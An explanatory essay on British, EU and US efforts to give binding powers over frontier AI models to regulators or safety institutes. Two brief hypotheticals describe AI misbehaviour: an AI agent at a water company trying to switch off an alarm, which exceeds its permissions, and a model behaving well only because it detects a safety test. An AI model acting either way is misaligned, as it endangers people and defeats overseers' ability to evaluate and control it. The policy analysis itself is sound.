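In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned in its report *Measuring Up* that Britain could introduce AI into public services faster than it can evaluate or govern it. The government still had no good way to tell whether its oversight of AI was working, according to Horton (2026) in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*.

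## Who is being given binding powers over frontier models

As of late 2026, Britain has no law for stopping a company from releasing a frontier model because it is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute can test a model and warn ministers that it is dangerous, but the company can still release it. The EU's AI Office has had the power to stop such a release since August, but most governments with a safety institute are still deciding whether to create that power and who should hold it.

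Governments can give binding powers over frontier models to a regulator of everyday AI harms, the safety institute or a new body. Their choice suggests where they think the usable capacity is. For example, a minister who put the data-protection authority in charge of frontier models would presumably believe that its investigators could do the work.

Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), looks to factory regulation as a historical model in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalling that early laws to protect children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Those laws had relied largely on local magistrates. In 1833 the state created a new body, the factory inspectorate, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills.

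In 1975 the factory inspectorate became part of the new Health and Safety Executive, which also took in a separate inspectorate that had licensed nuclear reactors since 1960. For decades afterwards, one regulator dealt with both unguarded machinery and reactors. But the nuclear specialists already had their expertise when they joined, and had not gained it by inspecting factories.

### The promise to put the institute on a statutory footing

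Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would follow within a year. It would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers.

Parliament can establish a body by law without making it a regulator. Britain's Climate Change Committee was created by an Act of Parliament, and ministers must respond to its progress reports, but it can't order a power station to close. Kyle's plan would have shown confidence in the institute as a tester, but wouldn't necessarily have let it block a model's release.

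Ministers never introduced the bill. In a letter of 23 September 2026, Narayan (2026) told the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was still examining how existing institutions and the regulatory framework needed to respond, and he did not rule out any option.

He sounded less keen on legislation at Labour's conference around the same time. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who copies their work without a licence, but the law does not ban training,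 and it does little about models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

### A human rights committee asks for a new regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is mostly about everyday harms. Over ten hearings, the committee of MPs and peers heard about sexualised deepfakes, prisoner-profiling software that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and systems that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

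The committee found that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, so some victims get no redress. It also objected that developers can pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems. It called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions. Its 20 recommendations would impose due diligence duties on developers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

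The existing regulators were less enthusiastic about a new one. Computer Weekly reported that they preferred a coordinating body to a single super-regulator, even though bodies such as Ofcom and the ICO have no power to approve or refuse AI products in advance. They had an interest in this outcome, since a super-regulator might take over some of their work. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI to medicines, pointing out that privacy and human rights law apply to drug companies too, but no developed country would go without a medicines regulator for that reason.

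A bill from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes is closer to what the regulators wanted. In *the urgent need for uk ai legislation now*, Holmes proposes an AI Authority that would coordinate the existing regulators, look for gaps and monitor systemic risks, but leave most of the capacity with those regulators.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new regulator even for discrimination and privacy, which British authorities have policed for decades. So politicians who ask for a new body may just think the existing regulators are badly coordinated or too weak, not that the risk lies outside their experience. The committee discusses both resources and technical expertise among the limits on regulators.

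Breese describes British legislators as caught between preventing catastrophe and addressing present harm. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, evidently wants to do both, since he is also behind a proposal to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, but the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

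### A clause in a cybersecurity bill

Ministers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, instead of writing an AI bill. They would consider using it to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI risks, including loss of control, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They also wanted to learn about near misses, which might include an AI agent at a water company that tries to switch off an alarm and fails only because it lacks permission. The same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told MPs that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess and manage the risks.

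Ministers tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. It is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow.

Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it goes much further and would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them to run tests, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used a frontier model, the law might treat the model's developer as a critical supplier.

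Smith complains that ministers introduced the clause when Parliament had little time left to examine it, and warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models. Smith also cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Those delays predate the clause, so they don't show what it would do, but the higher European figure gives some support to the worry that regulation reduces access to models.

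The clause would first give power to ministers, who would write the detailed rules. But sector regulators enforce the cybersecurity rules that the bill builds on. For example, Ofcom covers digital infrastructure and the ICO covers cloud services. If ministers keep that arrangement, some regulators of everyday harms will share binding powers over frontier developers.

These regulators would still need the institute's help to work out why a model had disobeyed its instructions. The institute is already working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

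The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill was still before Parliament at the end of that week, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises the institute's expertise and seeks to protect its voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talent. But it stresses that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies do not have to hand over a model before release, disclose an incident, or act when the institute's safety assessment differs from their own.

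The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Existing British bodies have done similar work on many of them, but rarely for AI.

| Gap | Closest existing experience in Britain |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Health and safety regulation |
| Legal power to get access to models | Data-protection and competition authorities, which can demand records |
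| Independent checks of companies' safety claims | The AI Security Institute |
| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Inspection of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes |
| Safety evidence before release | The medicines regulator |
| Mandatory incident reports | Aviation, medicines and cybersecurity regulators |
| Power to restrict or stop a release | Product-safety and medicines regulators |
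| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as downloadable models | No close equivalent |
| Liability and redress | Courts and ombudsmen |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employment law and financial regulators |

The institute's experience is mostly in independent checks. Harm regulators have more practice at demanding evidence, collecting incident reports and taking products off the market. But a medicines assessor who can see that a drug trial was too small might not notice that a model behaved well only because it detected a safety test.

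The committee's summary doesn't name a body to hold the new powers. It assigns decisions about acceptable risk to the government, which is accountable to Parliament. It also suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, similar to employers' existing duty to protect their workers. The advantage of a general duty is that a company can be responsible for a danger that no regulator foresaw.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered questions from senior MPs on 30 November. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, published the exchange in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham set out four principles, none of which includes an enforcer: human control at every level, transparency from developers, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the AI laboratories, much as American bank examiners work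 inside the largest banks.

By early December, Burnham was prioritising international principles over a dedicated British AI bill. The government therefore kept the institute's testing voluntary and left most uses of AI to existing regulators. The cybersecurity bill was its main attempt to cover frontier developers in legislation.

### Whether the institute should become a regulator

The dispute over the institute's future is mainly about whether legal powers would make it better or worse at testing. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, wants it to have enforcement powers. The people who discover a dangerous ability in a model understand it best, and they could act within hours if they had those powers. A separate regulator would have to trust their findings or repeat the tests.

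Voluntary cooperation is also unreliable. Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's account of how it uses AI to keep AI safe.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, argues that regulatory powers would weaken trust in the government's AI safety institute as a technical body. A company might willingly show testers an unfinished model or admit to an embarrassing failure, but if the testers could fine it, its lawyers would want to check everything first.

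British regulators provide examples for both sides. In aviation, one body investigates accidents without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. The separation encourages pilots and airlines to speak freely. The medicines regulator both assesses safety evidence and decides on licences, and companies supply the evidence because they can't sell a drug without it. Trust would matter less to the AI institute if the law required companies to cooperate, but it would still matter for problems that testers didn't know to ask about.

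In 2025, some researchers proposed instead leaving the institute as it is and creating a separate regulator that works from broad principles. Britain's financial regulator already works partly this way, for instance by requiring firms to treat customers fairly. An AI company might have to show that it had reduced the risk of misuse to a tolerable level, by whatever method worked. Such a law would go out of date more slowly than a detailed rulebook. But the regulator would need staff who could judge complicated technical arguments, and it would have to compete with the institute to hire them.

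The Ada Lovelace Institute also favours a dedicated regulator, which could compel companies to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. In July the group described the government's testers as world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Two years earlier it wanted the safety institute itself to have legal powers, alongside the sector regulators.

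A separate regulator might protect companies' trust in the institute less than its supporters hope. If the regulator forced a company to hand over a model and then sent it to the institute for testing, the company would have good reason to treat the testers as part of the regulator. Parliament could reduce this risk by specifying which findings the institute must pass on to the regulator and which it may keep confidential.

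All these proposals assume that the institute's staff know how to test frontier models, and none would give the main job to the privacy or equality regulator. This is some evidence that people close to the subject see the institute as the main source of technical capacity, though they disagree about who should use it.

### American bills and a New York regulator

In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would give the American center a basis in law for evaluating models and developing guidelines. Companies would still take part voluntarily, so the center would not become a regulator. The bill's main benefit would be that a commerce secretary could no longer abolish the center at will. The same committee approved a similar bill in September 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. The new bill will also expire unless it becomes law by early January 2027.

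Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make testing compulsory. It would place the testing in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons, and fine developers at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part. The choice of department suggests the senators valued experience with secret and catastrophic technology more than experience with consumers. Congress has not passed that bill either.

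New York did choose a regulator of everyday harms. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

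The department has dealt with everyday AI harms before. In 2019 customers complained that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and concluded in 2021 that the bank behind the card had not broken fair-lending law. In 2024 it told insurers to check that their AI systems did not discriminate unfairly. It has also enforced cybersecurity rules for financial firms since 2017.

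This is perhaps the clearest case so far of a government giving frontier oversight to a regulator with experience of everyday AI harms. But the department was also a practical choice because it charges the firms it regulates for the cost of regulating them. Under California's 2025 law, by contrast, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law.

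### Laws and recommendations compared

| Law or proposal | Who holds or would hold the powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, inside a Commission department | In force for frontier models |
| California's 2025 law | Attorney general, with reports to the emergency office | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |
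| British cybersecurity clause | Ministers, perhaps with sector regulators | Before Parliament |
| Kyle's 2024 plan | The safety institute would get binding access to models | Never introduced |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | A new regulator | Recommendation |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A dedicated regulator | Recommendation |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Department of Energy | Not passed |
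| House bill on the American center | Nobody, because testing would stay voluntary | Approved in committee |

The enacted laws all put frontier oversight inside existing organisations, while the main British recommendations are for a new regulator. Cost may explain part of the difference, because a committee can recommend a regulator without having to fund it. Creating a separate organisation also takes time, so a government that wants powers soon may choose an established department even if it doubts that the staff have the right skills.

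Proposals can also change a great deal before they become law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not include an office in the Department of Financial Services. That office came out of later negotiations with the governor, so the legislature's version lacked the part most relevant to where New York saw useful capacity. The British recommendations could change just as much, or never be adopted.

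Even a finished law is evidence only of what politicians believed about an agency, or what they could agree on. New York's choice would be stronger evidence that capacity carries over from everyday harms to catastrophic risk if the new office assigned its bank examiners or discrimination investigators to frontier developers. There is no public evidence that any of the bodies in the table has yet used a binding power to block a frontier model, so their performance can't settle the question either.
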